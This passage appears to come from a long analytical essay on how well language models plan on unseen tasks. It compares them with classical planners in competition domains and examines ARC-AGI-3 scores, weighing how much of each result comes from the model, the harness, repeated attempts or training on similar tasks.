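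The finding that best withstands the criticism is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. But this shows a weakness of one model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same puzzle easily. The broader claim that reasoning models face a fundamental barrier has held up poorly, because later models have written valid plans with hundreds of steps.

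### New tasks in eight competition domains

The most thorough comparison with classical planners is *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025). They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, and later extended the comparison to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model. The tasks were far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

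Each language model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it couldn't write a search program. VAL checked the plans. The comparison planners were LAMA and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, each with 30 minutes and 8 gibibytes of memory per task. In the table, "obf." marks results with all names replaced by random strings, which makes no difference to the planners.

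| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obf. | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obf. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (lifts) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
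| Sokoban | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| **Total of 360** | **204** | **227** | **234** | **205** | **152** | **245** | **231** |

GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 20 when they used ordinary names and none when they didn't. GPT-5 matched LAMA on the tasks with ordinary names, and one of its plans had 1,729 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, compared with 234 for the best planner.

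The evidence for a lead over Scorpion Maidu is weaker than the evidence for progress. The lead would have disappeared if the test had left out either the Childsnack or the Spanner domain. Choosing the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks. The result therefore supports the claim in the paper's title, that the models rival the planners, more strongly than it supports a claim that they are superior.

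The differences between domains are more informative than the totals. Language models did best in Childsnack, where the task is to make and serve sandwiches, and in Spanner. Corrêa and colleagues note that plans in these domains repeat the same patterns of actions. The planners were well ahead in Rovers, where several vehicles collect samples and send back data. LAMA solved 34 tasks there and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16. The planners also led in Sokoban, where some moves lead to dead ends, and in Miconic, where they solved every task. Miconic's lift tasks are easy to plan but can need over 1,000 steps, so some of the models' failures there were probably slips in long answers.

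The planners also needed far less computing power. They ran on a single processor core and typically solved tasks within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1, one of the weaker language models in the study, needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of GPU memory. Even when a language model solves as many tasks as a planner, it uses orders of magnitude more energy.

The experiment accepted any valid plan, so it provides no evidence that the models can find the shortest one. None of the models can guarantee that a plan is the shortest, and Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when that guarantee matters.

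### Recognition and the effect of obfuscation

Random names didn't fully hide the domains from Gemini 3.1 Pro. In its written reasoning, it regularly identified Blocks, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. If its success had depended on recognising familiar domains, it should have lost many more tasks in the four it didn't recognise.

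| Domains | Solved with ordinary names | Solved after obfuscation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four that it recognised | 104 | 97 | −7 |
| Four that it did not recognise | 141 | 134 | −7 |

In the unrecognised domains, the model lost only 4, 1, 1 and 1 tasks. This is good evidence that neither familiar names nor open recognition explains most of its success. It isn't conclusive, because a model might use what it learned about Spanner without writing the word. The model also had only one attempt per task, and some scores rose after obfuscation, such as Transport from 30 to 34, so changes of a few tasks in one domain may be chance.

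Other models relied more on names. GPT-5 fell from 205 tasks solved to 152, and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93. Obfuscation also makes a task harder to read, so each drop may overstate how much of the model's success came from memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more tokens on the obfuscated tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536, so it may have failed some of them only because it ran out of tokens.

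In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) show how much harder a task can become when only its names change. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to invent names that make other models fail, and used a solver to confirm that every renamed task still had a solution. The table shows how often two 2025 reasoning models succeeded when they wrote the whole plan in one answer.

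| Task and model | Original names | Random English words | Optimised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key and open a door, DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| The same, o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Blocks, DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Blocks, o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |

DeepSeek-R1 could usually work out what the optimised names stood for when Obadinma and Zhu asked it to. It then planned well using its own translations, even for sets of names it had failed with before. It could evidently plan these tasks and interpret the names, but often failed when it had to do both at once. Kambhampati's group had suggested a similar test in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). They predicted that if a model could combine steps of reasoning, giving it the translations would greatly reduce the gap in performance between disguised and ordinary tasks.

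Success on a task with obfuscated names is more informative than failure, because it shows that the model didn't depend on the original names. A model that fails may have needed those names to recall a solution, or the new names may simply have confused it.

GPT-5.4 may be slightly newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its PlanBench results don't settle how newer models compare. La Malfa and colleagues found that it did much worse on its own than with translation into PDDL. The smaller GPT-5-mini did better on its own, however, so these scores are probably a poor guide to what GPT-5.4 can do.

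### The 8-puzzle

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, November 2025) reports much less favourable results. Schepanowski and Ling tested four models on the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. The puzzle has 181,440 solvable positions, all within 31 moves of the goal, so an ordinary search program can solve it easily. The models had no tools and attempted 50 random puzzles.

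GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 8% of the puzzles with only the rules, 22% with worked examples and 30% with examples of a search. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle under one of the prompts and none under the others. Many attempts ended with an illegal move because the model no longer tracked the board correctly.

GPT-5-Thinking solved 68% of the puzzles when it was given up to three more attempts, a description of each error and the length of the shortest solution. Each solved puzzle took 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens on average. Its solutions averaged 49 moves, when 21 would have been enough.

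In the last experiment, a program listed the legal moves and the model only had to pick one. No model solved any of the puzzles, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position every time. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when they don't have to work out which moves are legal.

This conclusion is too strong, because the setup made it hard to use a plan. Each call showed the model the current board, the legal moves and its previous move, but not its earlier reasoning or the other positions it had visited. The model had to start planning again before every move and couldn't tell when it was about to return to a position from several moves earlier. A model that worked out a complete solution each time could still have succeeded, so the result shows that the models weren't doing this. But GPT-5-Thinking had solved up to 30% of the puzzles when it could write the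 whole plan at once, so its score of zero can't reflect only its planning ability.

The 30% is harder to dismiss. It is well below the 57% that GPT-5 achieved on the tasks of Corrêa and colleagues, even though many of those needed far longer plans. The prompts differed, which may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that a simple routine solves most tasks in domains such as Spanner, while the 8-puzzle requires a model to look ahead and track the board exactly after every move. Sokoban makes similar demands, and the planners also do better there. These models may have been better at applying strategies than at searching, but 50 instances of one puzzle can't establish that.

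### Whether short plans suggest recall

The length of a plan may also help show whether an agent planned or remembered. Göbel and colleagues, who tested step-by-step feedback with Claude Haiku 4.5, compared plan lengths on the 49 blocks tasks that all their methods solved. The table shows average lengths for some of these tasks, which the competition had ordered roughly by difficulty. The improved LAMA plans come from a version that kept shortening its plan until its three minutes ran out.

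| Position in the competition's list | LAMA, first plan | LAMA, improved plan | Claude, whole plan | Claude, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 27.4 | 30.6 |
| 21–30 | 60.0 | 36.2 | 40.4 | 44.7 |
| 41–50 | 197.1 | 92.6 | 78.0 | 78.6 |
| 51–60 | 215.5 | 144.5 | 99.5 | 124.5 |

Claude usually found shorter plans than a program designed to shorten plans. Göbel and colleagues argue that this looks like recall. A person of moderate skill would often find a clumsy plan first and then improve it, but Claude seemed to produce either a very short plan or none. Seeing the result of each action didn't make its plans shorter. The tasks were also old competition instances in a very well-documented domain.

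The argument is suggestive, but a simpler explanation is that Claude remembered a general method for stacking blocks rather than the answers to particular tasks. LAMA sets a low standard here because it uses no special knowledge of blocks. Gupta and Nau's strategy produces fairly short plans without search or any memory of particular instances, so a model that had learned something like it could write short plans for tasks it had never seen.

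Göbel and colleagues say they can't confirm the explanation without experiments on less familiar domains. A first test would be to give the model new instances of the same size. Its success rate should fall sharply if it had memorized individual plans, while both its success rate and the length of its plans should stay about the same if it had learned a strategy.

### What a positive result shows

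In Corrêa and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro found valid plans for 68% of new and often very large tasks in eight public domains, and for 64% when the names were meaningless. It had complete rules and a goal in PDDL, one attempt and no tools. Memorized plans can't explain these results, because even twenty blocks allow far too many possible tasks to store a plan for each.

A stored strategy could explain some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's results. In the blocks domain, the model often used the unstack-and-rebuild strategy, which needs no search. In other cases its reasoning showed more general problem-solving. Carrying out a known strategy on hundreds of blocks is useful, and it counts as planning in the broad sense of working out the actions before taking them. But it doesn't show that the model could find a plan where no known strategy works.

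The result also doesn't extend to new domains. An obfuscated domain has new names but the same rules, and all eight sets of rules were public before the models were trained. To test a new domain, researchers have to write new rules and use a classical planner to check that the tasks are solvable and not trivial. Even then, the model receives the rules, so success wouldn't show that it could discover them itself, as players of ARC-AGI-3 must.

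One easy test is to change a single rule so that the familiar strategy fails. If the table has room for only three towers, a model that puts every block on the table will break a precondition when it starts a fourth, and VAL will reject its plan. A model that solves these tasks as often as the ordinary ones must have taken the new rule into account. That would be better evidence of planning than a higher score under the old rules. Researchers would still have to look inside the network to find out how it chose its moves, as Bush and colleagues did with their Sokoban agent.

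## How much of a result on unseen tasks belongs to the model

An agent may solve an unseen task because of its model, its harness, or earlier training on tasks of the same kind. The ARC-AGI-3 games provide the best evidence for separating these causes, because most of the games are hidden and ARC Prize has tested several models with two harnesses.

### Scores from March to November 2026

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 *semi-private* games and 55 fully private ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private games. It has to send these to the companies' servers, so it requires the companies to agree not to keep the data. The fully private games are for a competition in which the agents run offline.

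The *standard harness* gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward the notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter*, which ARC Prize introduced in September, also uses the model provider's own features for long conversations, such as keeping the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. All scores below are for the semi-private games.

| Month | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
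|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at launch | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% (harness not labelled) |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* gives one score per model without naming the harness. The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Faisal gives 81.2% for Fable 5.2, but Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka", gives 79%. Fable's 97.7% is probably an adapter score.

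With the standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is good evidence that its models improved. But many news reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, and so also counted the change of harness as progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had published this comparison too. The harness can also change which model ranks higher. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about ten points with the standard harness, but is slightly behind without it.

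Scores on the public games don't belong in this table. With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize called the public games materially easier in its April paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, but according to its *Official Testing Policy*, they are now the harder set. Sol's scores fit the paper better, but results from one model aren't enough to settle which set is harder.

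### What the official harness discarded

OpenAI was puzzled that a model able to finish the video game Pokémon FireRed did so badly at simple puzzles. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to two features of the harness:

- After every move, it deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each time.
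- When the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest messages. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see at most 42 frames.

By level 3, Sol might no longer have access to a rule it had discovered on level 1, unless it had kept repeating the rule in its notes.

OpenAI reran the public games, this time retaining the reasoning and using compaction instead of deletion. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output because it no longer had to work out the game again before every move. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

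A company testing its own model on public games is not the most neutral source, and OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two changes. But ARC Prize found a similar effect when it ran GPT-6 Astra on the hidden games at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
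| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences in the last column mean little. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even in games the systems solved.

In the standard column, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low effort. One possible but untested explanation is that a model with no private reasoning works through the task in its reply, which the harness keeps, while a model at low effort reasons privately and loses the result.

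Retained reasoning probably isn't the main reason for the adapter's advantage either. The adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points with reasoning effort set to none, when there should be little private reasoning to retain. Much of the gain must come from how the adapter preserves the rest of the conversation.

### Why the credit can't be divided exactly

Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 99.9% are 92.1 points apart. If we change the model first and then the harness, the better model adds 54.9 points and the adapter 37.2. If we change the harness first, we need Sol's score on the semi-private games with the adapter, which ARC Prize has not published. If the adapter had added 25 points to Sol's score there, as it did on the public games in OpenAI's experiment, the harness would account for 25 points and the model for 67.

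Both calculations are correct. They disagree because a harness helps some models more than others. Switching from the standard harness to the adapter added 48 points for Gemini 4 Argon, but probably fewer than 20 for Fable 5.2, which already did well without it. A report is therefore most useful if it gives the score for each combination of model and harness, without assigning a percentage of the result to either.

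### Whether a harness is outside help

In April, ARC Prize argued that a score achieved with a harness built for its games measures the intelligence of the people who built the harness. It wanted to test models as it would a person who walks into a testing centre with no briefing. To show how far outside help can go, it announced a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions. Less obvious help, such as choosing which tools the model gets, can also raise a score without making the model better at other tasks.

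ARC Prize supported this view with an experiment. It hired researchers to build harnesses, gave them access to only three games, and then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that a harness's success on games its builders have seen doesn't carry over to games they haven't.

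The tr87 result suggests the opposite. That game wasn't one of the three either, so the harness evidently contained something useful for at least one new game. The experiment shows that a harness can help much more on some games than on others, which is a good reason to test it on many hidden games, but it doesn't show that all harnesses are tailored to particular games.

OpenAI replied that discarding memory misrepresents the model. It trains its models with their reasoning retained, and ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, retain it too, so the official harness tested Sol in a condition that ordinary users never encounter. The comparison with people supports OpenAI here, because human players could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier.

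ARC Prize still considers the standard harness useful because every company is tested with the same one, and it believes a future general intelligence should be able to cope with that harness. Deciding what to write down is a skill, and Astra seems much better at it than Sol was. But a model that takes poor notes may still be good at working out rules, and one can't tell from a low score on the standard harness which skill was missing.

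The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, ruled out harnesses made for it or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that are available to every customer, even if they differ between companies, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". The Decoder took this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. It also asked whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If so, part of the gap between Sol and Opus 5 in July came from different test conditions.

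Reporting results from both harnesses, as ARC Prize has done since September, is a sensible solution. It also fits a prediction in the April paper that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up in the companies' own products, as step-by-step reasoning already had.

Scores also depend on conditions that the two harnesses don't cover. Under the April rules, a run ends if the agent takes more than five times the human baseline on any level. ARC Prize called the effect on scores negligible, because such a level would earn less than 4% anyway. But the agent also gets no credit for later levels. An agent that needs six times the baseline on level 2 of a six-level game, but would match the baseline on every other level, would score 91% without the limit and 5% with it.

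### Perfect scores on the public games

NVIDIA (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 completed all 183 levels of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games and scored 100% when run in an agent called AVO (Agentic Variation Operators). NVIDIA originally used AVO to write faster programs for graphics chips. The agent repeatedly inspects its work, plans a change, makes it and tests it. It has tools and a memory that lasts throughout the task, and a supervisor monitors its attempts and can intervene when progress stalls. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA replaced only the tools and tests specific to the task.

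This is good evidence that an agent designed for other long tasks can also handle games with unknown rules. The evidence for NVIDIA's claim to have lifted Opus 5 from a 30% baseline is weaker. That figure matches the model's official score, which is for the semi-private games, so the comparison changes the games as well as the harness. ARC Prize also tested Opus 5 only at high effort, below its maximum, because the testing window was short (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Developers can also look at the public games before adapting an agent to them. Comparisons of OpenAI's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% also mix public and semi-private games.

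A score also depends on how a developer counts attempts. For the Schema harness's headline scores in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or more effort, and kept the higher result. They disclose this rule, but it can only raise the score. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a game on each attempt would have a 75% chance of completing it at least once in two attempts.

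An agent may also start with knowledge from earlier attempts. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. This is an interesting way to pass knowledge between models, but it meant that Gemini no longer faced unknown rules.

A powerful harness doesn't guarantee a good score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where most scores are self-reported, includes ARC Prize's own adaptation of the agent OpenClaw. The agent had memory and could run code, but scored only 5.2% on the public games in May. The leaderboard is a poor guide to which harness is best because the entries use different models.

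### Training on similar tasks

Hidden games stop a model from memorizing solutions, but developers can still train it on games of the same kind. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI tests. In those tests, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The model receives the grids as numbers from 0 to 9.

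While solving one of these tasks, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC tasks use the same colours for those numbers, but the prompt included neither the colour code nor the name of the test. Matching ten colours to ten numbers at random would get both right only one time in 90, so the model had almost certainly learned the code in training.

This shows that Gemini 3 had learned about ARC tasks, but not that its training data included the hidden ones. The public tasks and their colour code have been online for years, and a model could learn both from ordinary web pages. It also doesn't show how much this knowledge helped. ARC Prize is more concerned that a developer can use a model to generate similar tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. Repeated millions of times, this could cover so many kinds of puzzle that few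 hidden tasks would require much adaptation. ARC Prize suspects that this has happened, accidentally or deliberately, but the colour code alone can't confirm it.

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones and kept most of the games hidden. It also tracks the gap between scores on the two sets, since a narrowing gap could mean the semi-private games have leaked. This check works less well now that the best scores on both sets are near 100%, because the gap closes with or without a leak.

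Developers can still generate thousands of games with grids, keys and levels. A model trained on them would face new rules in the hidden games, but it would have practised finding rules in that format, much as DeepMind's AdA had practised with hidden rules of a familiar kind. The games contain no words, so removing familiar ones, as obfuscation does in planning tests, wouldn't help. A better check is to test the same model on unknown rules in a different format. GPT-6 Astra, running at maximum effort and without Schema, passed one such check by winning 19 of 21 text games with hidden rules. Practice on grid games alone is unlikely to explain that result.

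### Open models without internet access

In the ARC Prize competition, agents run offline on limited hardware, so entrants can't call the leading commercial models. Faisal reports that the company Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest for ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, although the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. Tufa Labs had also won the first stage in June, with 1.21%. In the separate contest for ARC-AGI-2, the older test with coloured grids, four teams passed 85% and the winner reached 91.25%. The top score a year earlier was 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

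The winning entries in June were simple. Tufa Labs let a 27-billion-parameter model write and run Python, and deleted the oldest messages when the conversation grew too long, much like the official harness that OpenAI criticised. The team found that its handmade tools reduced the model's performance, and that the gains came from better models and from showing the model pictures of the game. ARC Prize notes that the third-placed entry scored best with most of its extra features turned off.

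A strong entry from the end of the contest was much more elaborate. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. To fit the model onto a single graphics card, Frieder removed parts of the network, stored many of the remaining numbers with three bits each, and trained the smaller version to recover lost accuracy. The agent tests its ideas with short series of moves. It records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs in files that it can still read after older text drops out of its input.

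This agent scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which uses hidden games. Kaggle, which hosts the contest, normally uses different hidden tasks for the final ranking, so the score doesn't show that Frieder's agent was better than Tufa Labs's.

Frieder credits many complementary choices in design, training and computing rather than any single component. This is plausible, partly because the agent had only nine hours for the whole test. Software that makes the model write faster gives it time for more moves and more thinking, which can raise the score without improving its reasoning. Competition scores measure how much a team can get out of an open model, so they are not comparable with the scores of commercial models that nobody has adapted to the games.

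### What a report of success should disclose

A reader needs several facts to judge a claim that an agent can solve unseen tasks:

| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What was new: the instance, goal, domain, or rules and goal | Success at one level of novelty may not carry over to another |
| Which tasks the test used, and who had access to them | Developers can tune an agent to tasks they can see |
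| What the harness keeps, removes and adds | The model may lose its own discoveries or receive someone else's |
| Who designed the harness, and for what | A general harness is more likely to help with other tasks |
| Every attempt, and the rule for choosing the reported score | Keeping the best of several attempts raises the score |
| Notes and programs from earlier attempts | The agent may already know the rules |
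| Training on similar tasks | The agent may have practised the kind of discovery that the test requires |
| Reasoning effort, cost and limits on time or actions | Another model might do as well with the same resources |

In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". That score comes from one run at high reasoning effort on 55 semi-private games with unknown rules and goals. The run used OpenAI's own context management and no code tools, and it cost $18,817. With the standard harness and the same effort, the model scored 54.8%. Readers would still need OpenAI to tell them how much the model had practised on similar games.
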